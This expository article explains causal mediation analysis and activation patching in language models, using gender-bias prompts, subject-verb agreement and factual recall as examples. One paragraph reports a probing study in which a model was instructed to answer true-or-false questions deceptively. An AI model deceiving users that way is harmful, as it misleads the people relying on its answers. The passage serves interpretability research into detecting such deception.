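# Causal mediation analysis in NLP: direct and indirect effects in the study of bias and factual knowledge

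## Language models and the idea of a mediator

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable, called the mediator. It comes from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers might use it to study whether a treatment helps patients directly or by changing their behavior. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In this setting, the cause is an edit to the input text, the mediator is a component inside the network, and the outcome is the model's prediction. Researchers have since used the method mainly to study social bias and to search for the places where a model recalls facts.

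### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Vig and colleagues use the prompt "The nurse said that" as their running example, and we assume here that each of its four words is one token. In their example, the model assigns 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", and spreads the rest over the other tokens in its vocabulary.

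Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first swaps each token for a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer after another. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the arithmetic of a standard layer. Leaving out a rescaling operation, it has two steps:

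h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add to the hidden state without overwriting it. The final hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus every module's additions, so it is natural to ask what a particular addition contributed.

Attn, the attention module, is the only place where tokens exchange information. It consists of several attention heads, each of which multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of "that" matches the key of "nurse", the more of the value of "nurse" the head adds to the hidden state of "that". The match is measured by a dot product, and a function called the softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. In models that generate text from left to right, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, and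 the prediction is computed from only the final hidden state of the last token, here "that". Any effect of "nurse" on the choice between "she" and "he" must therefore reach "that" through attention heads.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) module works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix to produce a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention mostly moves and combines information across tokens, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. A "neuron" is a single entry in one of these lists. Vig and colleagues use the word for an entry in a hidden state, while many other writers use it for an entry in the MLP's longer inner list.

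After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state of "that" into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give the probabilities. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. In the example, "she" is about seven times as likely as "he", which corresponds to a gap of about 2.0. A component that reduced the gap by that much would erase the preference. Newer models change details of the modules (DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs) but keep this general structure.

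### What tests and probes leave open

A researcher might want to know which of these parts make the model prefer "she". Before mediation analysis, researchers mostly either tested a model's outputs or read information out of its hidden states.

A behavioural test gives the model chosen prompts and records its outputs. Run over a few hundred professions, it will show whether the model favours "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors, and how strongly. It doesn't show how the model produces those outputs, and Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can rely on very different computations. In one hypothetical model, a single attention head might carry the stereotype from "nurse" to the last token, while in another, small contributions from every layer might add up to the same probabilities of 22.4% and 3.1%.

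To train a probing classifier, a researcher freezes the model, collects its hidden states for many sentences, labels each sentence with a property such as the tense of the main verb, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people often take a high score to mean that the information is present and extractable, and a low score to mean that it is absent, but either reading can be wrong. A low score may only mean that the probe was too simple. A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its original score.

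Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, built on architectures older than transformers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% when the same encoder was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting from random vectors instead reduced the same encoder's score from 74.6% to 63.0%. This explains how tense got into the encoder, but it gives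 no reason to think the encoder relied on it.

A model may use information that it does not need, so showing that the information is unnecessary does not show that it is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) addresses this by intervening in a vision transformer that counts objects in images. The network gathers its answer in an extra token called CLS. By the middle layers, a probe can read the count from this token about 90% of the time, yet patching the token there (overwriting its hidden state) does not change the prediction. In the early layers, by contrast, the image patches that contain the objects strongly influence the prediction, although a probe reads the total count from them poorly.

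The evidence from a current type of language model is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the hidden state down into thousands of separate features and removed some of them. Removing random features flipped 1% of the answers. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6%, and removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13%, or 27% with a larger set. On held-out statements the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. So the features a probe weights most do have some bearing on this model's behaviour, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter most.

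Probing researchers have long known about the problem. One solution, amnesic probing, deletes the direction that the probe identified in the hidden state and checks whether the output changes. The probe is then used to choose the intervention, and the conclusion depends on the intervention's effect.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

The vocabulary for this comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or strengthen or weaken the drug. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin. A health service deciding whether to offer the drug cares about the combined effect, while a manufacturer considering removing the side effect wants to know whether the drug would still work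 if it no longer led patients to take aspirin.

Patient records alone could mislead here. People who take aspirin are more likely to be on the drug, so if they recover more often, the drug may be the reason. To learn what aspirin does, someone has to intervene and set each patient's intake, regardless of what the patient would otherwise have taken. Pearl's do-operator, written do(X = x), distinguishes such an intervention from observing that X has the value x. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the operation as surgery on a causal diagram, which removes the arrows pointing into X and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If a trial fixes everyone's aspirin at one tablet, headaches no longer affect who takes it, but the tablet still has the same effect on the body. A probe is like the patient records in that it shows a correlation, in this case between a hidden state and a property.

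A unit is the single case on which an intervention acts, here one patient. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the outcome that unit u would have under do(X = x). An effect compares two such outcomes because, as *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) stresses, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. Let x* be the reference treatment (no drug) and x the changed one (the drug). For a patient who took the drug, the outcome under x is observed, while the outcome under x* is a counterfactual, meaning the outcome the same patient would have had without the drug.

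Nobody can observe the same individual's outcomes under two alternative treatments, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a nine-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Researchers usually estimate an average effect instead, by assigning treatments at random to a large group and comparing the average outcomes.

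Even a randomised trial does not provide all the information that mediation analysis needs. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug from a patient and give them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The only sure way to learn that amount is to give the patient the drug, but then the patient is no longer untreated. A second group does not solve the problem because it contains different people. Pearl, following the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, concludes that ordinary experiments generally cannot measure such effects without further assumptions.

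Defining a direct effect also poses a problem that more data would not solve. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is zero, but it works if the patient is given aspirin with or without the drug. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, so anyone who describes a "direct" effect has to specify the level at which the mediator is held fixed.

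### The same case inside a model

Vig and colleagues apply the drug example to language models. The text edit corresponds to the drug, a component of the network to the aspirin, and the prediction to the recovery.

| Role | Drug trial | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit (u) | one patient | one prompt, "The nurse said that" |
| Reference input (x*) | no drug | the prompt as it stands |
| Changed input (x) | the drug | "nurse" becomes "man" |
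| Mediator (Z) | aspirin taken | the output of a chosen component, such as one attention head |
| Outcome (Y) | recovery | probability of "he" divided by probability of "she" |

By convention, a prompt remains the same unit after its key word is changed. The unit is the original sentence, and the edit is a treatment applied to it, like a drug given to a patient. Holland's restriction on causes does not rule out such edits. He held that schooling can cause a student's test score but that the student's gender cannot, because a student could not have had a different gender in the way that they could have had different schooling. A researcher can change the gender of a word in a prompt.

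The model also comes with its causal diagram, whereas medical researchers have to argue about which arrows belong in theirs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation graph as the full causal graph, with every component a possible mediator between input and output. This gives the analyst many mediators to choose from. A mediator can be one neuron, a head, the output of an MLP module or a whole hidden state. It can also be any group of neurons, and n neurons have 2^n possible groups. Or it can be a direction in the space of hidden states that lines up with no single neuron and takes extra tools to find.

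Unlike a patient in a clinic, the same unit can go through every treatment, so both outcomes can be observed. On the original prompt, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. On "The man said that", it gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13. With little extra work, the researcher can also run the equivalent of an experiment that a doctor cannot, which is to give an untreated patient the aspirin that the same patient would have taken if treated. The researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and saves the output of one head, then runs it on "The nurse said that" and replaces that head's output with the saved one.

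Holland had already set out two conditions under which one unit can legitimately be tested twice: the response must not depend on when the test takes place, and the first treatment must not alter the second result. A light switch plausibly meets both conditions, but a patient usually does not. A language model with fixed weights meets them by design, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the weights and the tokens, and one run does not affect the next. A researcher can therefore compute the counterfactual for a single prompt instead of inferring it from other cases. Claims about a model's behaviour in general still require statistics, since a researcher can run only a sample of prompts and has to average over them.

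The advantage holds straightforwardly for probabilities, but generated text needs more care. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the logits, which the network computes without randomness, from the random draw that picks each word. If a researcher alters a component and lets the model write a new sentence, it differs from the original partly because the random draws differed. The new sentence therefore shows what the altered model tends to write, but not what the original sentence would have been with the alteration. To find that counterfactual sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues treat each draw as adding a random number to every logit and picking the word with the largest sum. They infer which random numbers could have produced the original sentence and reuse them in the altered model. The result depends partly on this account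 of the draw, because two accounts can agree on the result of every intervention and still imply different counterfactual sentences. The ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" avoids this problem because it involves no draw.

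## How total, direct and indirect effects are defined

Mediation analysis today uses definitions from two papers. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland tried to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In 2001, Pearl adopted their definitions under new names and extended them to any chosen set of causal paths.

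### Four comparisons

Each effect compares two outcomes of the same unit, such as one patient or one prompt. Y(x), short for Y_x(u), is the outcome the unit u would have under input x, and Z(x) is the value its mediator would take. Y(x, z) is the outcome if the input is set to x and the mediator to z. If only the input is set, the mediator takes the value Z(x), so Y(x) = Y(x, Z(x)).

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the input goes from x* to x and the mediator responds as it normally would:

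TE = Y(x) − Y(x*)

For the controlled direct effect, the analyst picks a value z and holds the mediator there under both inputs:

CDE(z) = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)

For the natural direct effect, the input changes but the mediator keeps the value it had under x*:

NDE = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

For the natural indirect effect, the input stays at x* but the mediator takes the value it would have had under x:

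NIE = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

In the drug example, the CDE at two tablets is the drug's effect on a patient who takes two aspirins with or without the drug. The NDE is the drug's effect on a patient who takes as much aspirin as they would without it. The NIE is the change in an untreated patient's outcome when they take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

The effect for a population is the average of the effects on its units, so the average NDE is E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]. The average CDE is calculated with every patient on the same dose of aspirin, while the average NDE is calculated with each patient on the dose they would take under x*. Pearl measures these effects as differences, but notes that a ratio or a proportional change would also work.

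A direct effect is direct only relative to the chosen mediator. If the mediator is aspirin and the drug also works by lowering blood pressure, any effect through blood pressure is part of the direct effect.

### Why an indirect effect needs a nested counterfactual

Holding aspirin fixed blocks the indirect route, which runs through aspirin, and leaves the direct one. The indirect route cannot be isolated in the same way, because the direct route has no variable to hold fixed, so there is no "controlled indirect effect". According to Pearl, researchers had considered the idea of an indirect effect to have no operational meaning.

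An indirect effect cannot be defined as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect (CDE). *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) explains that the CDE can depend on the mediator value z even when the input has no influence on the mediator. Suppose half of all patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points without aspirin and by 50 with it. The total effect is 35 points. Subtracting the CDE at zero aspirin leaves an "indirect effect" of 15 points, although the drug does not change anyone's aspirin intake.

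Pearl's solution is the nested counterfactual Y(x*, Z(x)). The process that determines aspirin intake receives x, as if the patient were on the drug, while the process that determines recovery receives the reference input x*. Since the direct input to recovery stays at its reference value, any change in the outcome must come through the mediator.

The patient from Pearl's paper who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin, shows how far apart these quantities can be. Write 1 for recovery, and assume that aspirin alone does nothing:

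| | No aspirin (Z = 0) | Aspirin (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug (x*) | 0 | 0 |
| Drug (x) | 0 | 1 |

Here Z(x*) is 0 and Z(x) is 1. The total effect is Y(x, 1) − Y(x*, 0) = 1, since the patient recovers if treated and not otherwise. The CDE is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it. The NDE, Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0), and the NIE, Y(x*, 1) − Y(x*, 0), are both 0, even though the drug cures the patient. A researcher who looked only at the NIE would conclude that aspirin was irrelevant, although the cure depends on it.

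### An example with numbers

For a population, let Z = 1 mean that a patient takes aspirin, and let the outcome be the recovery rate:

| | Share taking aspirin | Recovery without aspirin | Recovery with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug (x*) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Drug (x) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Assume for now that the patients who take aspirin are no different from the others in how they would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. The average outcome is then a weighted sum. Two of the sums describe ordinary situations, and the other two are nested counterfactuals:

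E[Y(x*)] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22

E[Y(x)] = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64

E[Y(x, Z(x*))] = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

E[Y(x*, Z(x))] = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26

Subtracting 0.22 from each of the last three gives TE = 0.42, NDE = 0.26 and NIE = 0.04.

Pearl's general formulas give the same results and make them easier to interpret:

NDE = Σ_z [E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x*, z)] P(z | x*)

NIE = Σ_z E(Y | x*, z) [P(z | x) − P(z | x*)]

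The NDE averages the controlled direct effects, weighting each by how common its mediator value is under x*. In the example, the CDE is 0.2 without aspirin and 0.5 with it, so the NDE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26. The NIE combines the drug's effect on aspirin-taking with aspirin's effect on untreated patients. The drug raises the share of patients who take aspirin by 0.4, and aspirin raises the recovery rate of untreated patients by 0.1, so the NIE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

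The two natural effects add up to 0.30, which leaves 0.12 of the total effect unaccounted for, because the drug and the aspirin interact.

### Pure and total effects

Robins and Greenland named effects according to how the route not under study is set. A "pure" effect leaves that route at its reference value, and a "total" effect leaves it at its changed value. Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl's natural direct effect is the pure direct effect under a new name.

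| Effect | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct (Pearl's NDE) | Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 0.26 |
| Total direct | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x)) | 0.38 |
| Pure indirect (Pearl's NIE) | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)) | 0.04 |
| Total indirect | Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*)) | 0.16 |

A pure effect of one kind and a total effect of the other always add up to the TE. Here, 0.26 + 0.16 and 0.38 + 0.04 both equal 0.42. Both sums include the 0.12, but it counts toward a different route in each.

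The names are not consistent across the literature. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, and others use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. On the numbers above, one paper would report an indirect effect of 0.04 and another 0.16, from the same data and under the same name.

*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) defends the pure indirect effect (NIE) over the total indirect effect (TE − NDE). The total indirect effect is the negative of the effect of moving the mediator back from Z(x) to Z(x*) while the input stays at x, so it describes the opposite transition from the TE and the NDE. Pearl still uses it to measure the part of the total effect that would disappear if the mediator could not respond, whereas the NIE measures the part that the mediator could produce alone.

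Pearl's illustration uses the same four rates as the table of recovery rates, but as exam success rates for a training programme that also gets students to do more homework. The programme raises the share of students who do over three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. Replacing it with a homework campaign that achieved the same increase in homework would produce only 7% of the programme's effect on exam success, but keeping the programme and letting students skip the extra homework would lose 30% of the effect.

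### Effects along a chosen path

With several mediators, a researcher may want the effect along one particular path. Pearl considers a model in which the input affects Z and W, Z also affects W, and Z and W together determine the outcome. Leaving out each unit's individual factors, its equations are:

z = f_Z(x)

w = f_W(z, x)

y = f_Y(z, w)

Suppose the question is how much of the effect travels from X to Z, then to W, then to Y. Holding Z or W fixed would block this path, since both have to vary along it. Pearl instead builds a modified model in which each arrow outside the path carries the value it would have under x*:

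z = f_Z(x)

w = f_W(z, x*)

y = f_Y(z*, w), where z* = f_Z(x*)

W receives the changed Z but the old input, and Y receives the changed W but the old Z. The path-specific effect is the total effect of x in this modified model.

For example, let z = x, w = z + x and y = z × w, and suppose the input x rises from 1 to 2. The outcome y rises from 1 × 2 = 2 to 2 × 4 = 8, so the total effect is 6. In the modified model, z is 2, w is 2 + 1 = 3, and y is 1 × 3 = 3. The effect of the path through both mediators is therefore 3 − 2 = 1.

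The natural effects are special cases of this construction. The NIE is the effect of changing the input along every path through the mediator, and the NDE is the effect of changing it along every path that avoids the mediator. In a transformer, if Z is an early attention head and W a later one, the path-specific effect is the part of the early head's influence that passes through the later head.

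### Estimating natural effects in people

Defining an effect does not guarantee that anyone can measure it. Statisticians call an effect identified if unlimited data of the available kind would fix its value. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, list four conditions that are jointly sufficient for identifying natural effects. In each case, researchers may first adjust for measured background variables such as age:

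- No hidden factor confounds the effect of the treatment on the outcome.
- No hidden factor confounds the effect of the treatment on the mediator.
- No hidden factor confounds the effect of the mediator on the outcome.
- Y(x, z) is statistically independent of Z(x*), for every z.

Assigning the drug at random prevents hidden factors from influencing who receives it. Severe illness, for example, could still make patients both more likely to take aspirin and less likely to recover. Assigning the aspirin at random as well would solve that problem, but as *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) observes, researchers could then no longer see how the drug changes aspirin-taking. They would need two trials, one that randomises only the drug and one that randomises both.

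The last condition is needed because even two perfect trials are not enough to determine the NDE. The trials measure how many patients take aspirin without the drug, and how well patients do on average with each combination of drug and aspirin. But the NDE depends on how the patients who would take aspirin without the drug respond to the drug and aspirin together. Researchers can use the overall average instead only if a patient's aspirin use when untreated is independent of how that patient would respond to the drug at a given level of aspirin. This condition is called cross-world independence because Z(x*) belongs to a world in which the patient is untreated, and Y(x, z) to one in which the same patient is treated.

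Pearl derives the condition from a structural model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term that stands for everything else. If the error terms are independent, then Z(x*) and Y(x, z) are too, because Z(x*) depends only on the mediator's error and Y(x, z) only on the outcome's error. Many applied studies adopt the condition by assuming independent errors, often without saying so.

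The assumption needed to estimate natural direct and indirect effects commonly fails when the treatment changes a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a job-training trial in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to workshops and another 552 received a booklet. The researchers wanted to know whether the workshops reduced depression by helping people find jobs. But the workshops may also have raised participants' confidence, which could both help them find a job and improve their mood directly. The nested counterfactual would then depend on each person's confidence with the workshop, to predict their depression, and without it, to predict whether they would find a job. These two levels of confidence are related because they belong to the same person, but only one can be observed for each participant, so measuring everyone's confidence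 would not solve the problem.

### The case against cross-world independence

Critics' main objection is that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator could show the assumption to be false. Robins and Richardson describe the view, which they trace to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, that a theory with such untestable predictions is not scientific. They also give Pearl's counterargument. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. The heart-attack rate among smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would then be E[Y(x, Z(x*))], with smoking as the treatment and blood pressure as the mediator. Once such cigarettes existed, an ordinary trial could check the prediction.

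The reply works only if the treatment really splits into two parts in this way, and even then the prediction can be wrong. Robins and Richardson imagine a substance made by the body that lowers blood pressure, except in smokers, because nicotine occupies all the receptors it needs. The substance also damages the arteries of the heart, but only in people exposed to tar. It therefore affects only blood pressure in non-smokers and only the heart in ordinary smokers. Because it doesn't confound the two in either group, trials of ordinary smoking would reveal no problem. In people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes, it would affect both, and the standard formula would give the wrong answer.

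The example is contrived, and its inventors leave readers to judge how realistic it is. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a more ordinary example and estimates how much it matters when the assumption fails. In this example, knee surgery improves quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. A hypothetical genetic marker slows walking only in people who keep their natural knee, and worsens scarring only in people who have the operation. The paper compares the standard formula with the true effects in 327,680 simulated settings. With a yes-or-no outcome and plausible parameters, the error never exceeded about 0.04, but the effects were also small, and in one case the error was almost 70% of the true NDE. The errors were largest where the marker strongly changed how surgery and walking speed interacted.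 The assumption therefore seems to go from fairly harmless to risky as interactions get stronger.

Researchers who reject the assumption can report bounds, the full range of values that the data allow without it. For the drug and aspirin example, with recovery as a yes-or-no outcome, Robins and Richardson's formula puts the NDE between −0.02 and 0.38, compared with 0.26 under the assumption. At the lower end, everyone who takes aspirin without the drug would recover on the drug alone, but not on the drug with aspirin. Trials of the drug and aspirin could not rule out this far-fetched case.

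*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) applies its method to real medical data, but the result is inconclusive because the bounds on the indirect effect are wide and include zero. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) uses linear programming to derive bounds that do not assume cross-world independence.

Another option is to define the effects differently. Didelez and colleagues give each treated patient a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution among untreated patients, instead of that patient's own untreated value. An experiment could in principle do this, and the cross-world assumption is no longer needed. But the result describes a population in which people have swapped aspirin habits, so it no longer isolates how the treatment works within each person. Andrews and Didelez add that these direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect.

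### Why a network does not need the assumption

Robins and Richardson describe an experiment that would measure the nested counterfactual directly. Researchers would set the treatment to x*, record the mediator, return each person to their earlier state, set the treatment to x and the mediator to its recorded value, and observe the outcome. Robins and Richardson note that the experiment is usually impossible, for example when the outcome is death.

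With a language model, the same experiment takes two runs. Inserting a head's output from "The man said that" into the run on "The nurse said that" gives Y(x*, Z(x)), and swapping the two prompts gives Y(x, Z(x*)). Because the network is deterministic and researchers can inspect every internal value, they can compute both natural effects for each prompt and average them, without the formulas that depend on cross-world independence.

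The assumption could easily be false for a network. For example, an attention head might respond most strongly to a change of profession in the sentences where its output most influences the next word. Combining the head's average response with its average influence would then understate the indirect effect. Patching each prompt separately accounts for this correlation.

Natural effects can still be computed in a network when the input changes other variables that affect both the mediator and the outcome. This is normal in a transformer, where the early layers feed a later head and also pass information around it. A variable of this kind made the natural effects impossible to identify in the job-training trial, but in a network the researcher only has to keep track of which routes count as direct. Pearl showed that the effect along the path from X through Z and W to Y cannot in general be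 identified from human data, even when no hidden factors connect the variables. The researcher can compute this effect in a network by giving each component the inputs it receives in the modified model.

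## How mediation analysis is applied to a language model

Researchers usually speak of activation patching when they rerun a model with an internal value saved from another input.

### The procedure

An analysis might compare the prompts "The nurse said that" (x*) and "The man said that" (x). They need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

1. Run the model on x*. Save the outcome, Y(x*), and the output of every component under study.
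2. Run the model on x and save the same values.
3. Pick one component, Z. Run the model on x* again, overwrite the output of Z with the value saved from x, and let the later layers compute from there as usual. The outcome is Y(x*, Z(x)).
4. Do the reverse: run the model on x with the value of Z saved from x*. The outcome is Y(x, Z(x*)).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other components, patching one at a time.
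6. Repeat all the steps for many pairs of prompts and average each effect.

The total effect is the outcome of step 2 minus Y(x*). The NIE is the outcome of step 3 minus Y(x*), and the NDE is the outcome of step 4 minus Y(x*).

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Measuring both natural effects for all 144 heads takes 2 + 144 + 144 = 290 forward passes per pair of prompts, or 87,000 for 300 pairs. Finer mediators require far more passes. A token's hidden state has 768 entries after each layer, so treating every entry as a mediator gives 9,216 mediators and 18,434 passes per pair. The largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1,600 entries per layer, has 76,800 such mediators.

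### An example: subject-verb agreement

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses this design to study how models choose between verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". A typical prompt is "The athlete", and the edit changes it to "The athletes". The outcome is the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the original prompt, divided by the probability of the form that is right for it.

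Each effect is a proportional change, so the total effect is Y(x)/Y(x*) − 1. If a model prefers the correct verb form by 50 to 1 on both prompts, Y rises from 0.02 to 50, and the total effect is 2,499. For GPT-2, the average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject.

Finlayson and colleagues then patched individual entries of the hidden states, which they call neurons, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They averaged the NIEs of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept growing toward the last layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement.

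They also patched attention heads but found no consistent pattern. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues that causal studies have still barely explored whether different constructions share the same heads.

### Choosing the contrast

The difference between the two inputs determines what information a patch carries. Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the gender the word suggests, but it also replaces a profession with a general word for a person, so an attention head that responds to either change can show an effect.

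Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example from a common test called indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has three attention heads, known as name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they altered the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

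A researcher can create a contrast without a second sentence by adding random noise to the vectors of the key word, which damages the information without replacing it. The run on the intact prompt is then the clean run, and the run on the damaged prompt is the corrupted run. Many authors also use these names when the second prompt is an ordinary sentence. Another option is to overwrite a component's output with its average over many texts, or with zeros. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zeros unprincipled unless the component's default value is zero. The component may never output its average or zero on a real input, so the result is not a natural effect in Pearl's sense.

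Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring MLP modules in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower with swaps and hardly stood out. In the test with names, noise and word swaps identified different sets of attention heads.

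Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states it never meets in ordinary text. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, these heads behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swaps wherever a suitable word exists, though they called their evidence tentative and did not dismiss earlier results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

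*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) complicates this advice. It compares two ways of ranking the heads of GPT-2 small, one by patching clean values into the corrupted run and the other by patching corrupted values into the clean run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the prompts differed only in which name went where, but 0.51 when the second prompt used unrelated names. A close contrast gives more stable results, but it answers a narrower question, and here it hid part of the mechanism. Four heads that help the model notice a repeated name all ranked outside the top 26 with the close contrast, while one of them ranked second with unrelated names.

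### Choosing the mediator and its position

A patch can replace only part of a hidden state, even a part that lines up with no particular neurons. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model saw examples that matched descriptions with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and then had to name the concept that fit a new description. From the hidden states for many concepts, Xu and colleagues identified a subspace, a set of about 1,180 directions out of 8,192, whose structure stayed similar from the middle layers onward. They patched only that part:

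h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. After the descriptions in the examples were scrambled, patching the subspace at around layer 40 recovered 91% of the log-probability that the right word had lost. Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. The comparison is needed because replacing any set of over a thousand directions could recover some of the loss.

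Researchers sometimes patch a window of several neighbouring layers together, as Zhang and Nanda did with the factual prompts. Their windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak from such a window is therefore weak evidence about any one layer in it.

The token position matters too, because the prediction depends only on the last token's final hidden state. In "The athlete", the subject is the last token, so a patch there can affect the verb even at the last layer. In "The mother behind the cars", a patch at "mother" can affect the verb only through later attention heads, so a patch to the last layer's output has no effect. If the patches in the agreement study were at the subject, this alone would explain why the effects fell to zero when other words came between subject and verb. The two patterns would then be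 weaker evidence for two mechanisms.

### Choosing the outcome measure

The same pair of runs can give very different numbers. With the probabilities from the running example, the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is:

| Outcome | "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "he" | 3.1% | 31.5% | 28.4 points |
| Probability of "he" divided by "she" | 0.14 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
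| Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | −1.98 | 2.57 | 4.55 |

The logit difference is the logarithm of the probability ratio, but averaging them over prompts can give different results. If a patch multiplies the ratio by 100 on one prompt and divides it by 100 on another, the changes in the logit difference cancel out. The proportional changes in the ratio are +99 and −0.99, which average to about 49, so a component whose effect has no consistent direction appears to have a large effect.

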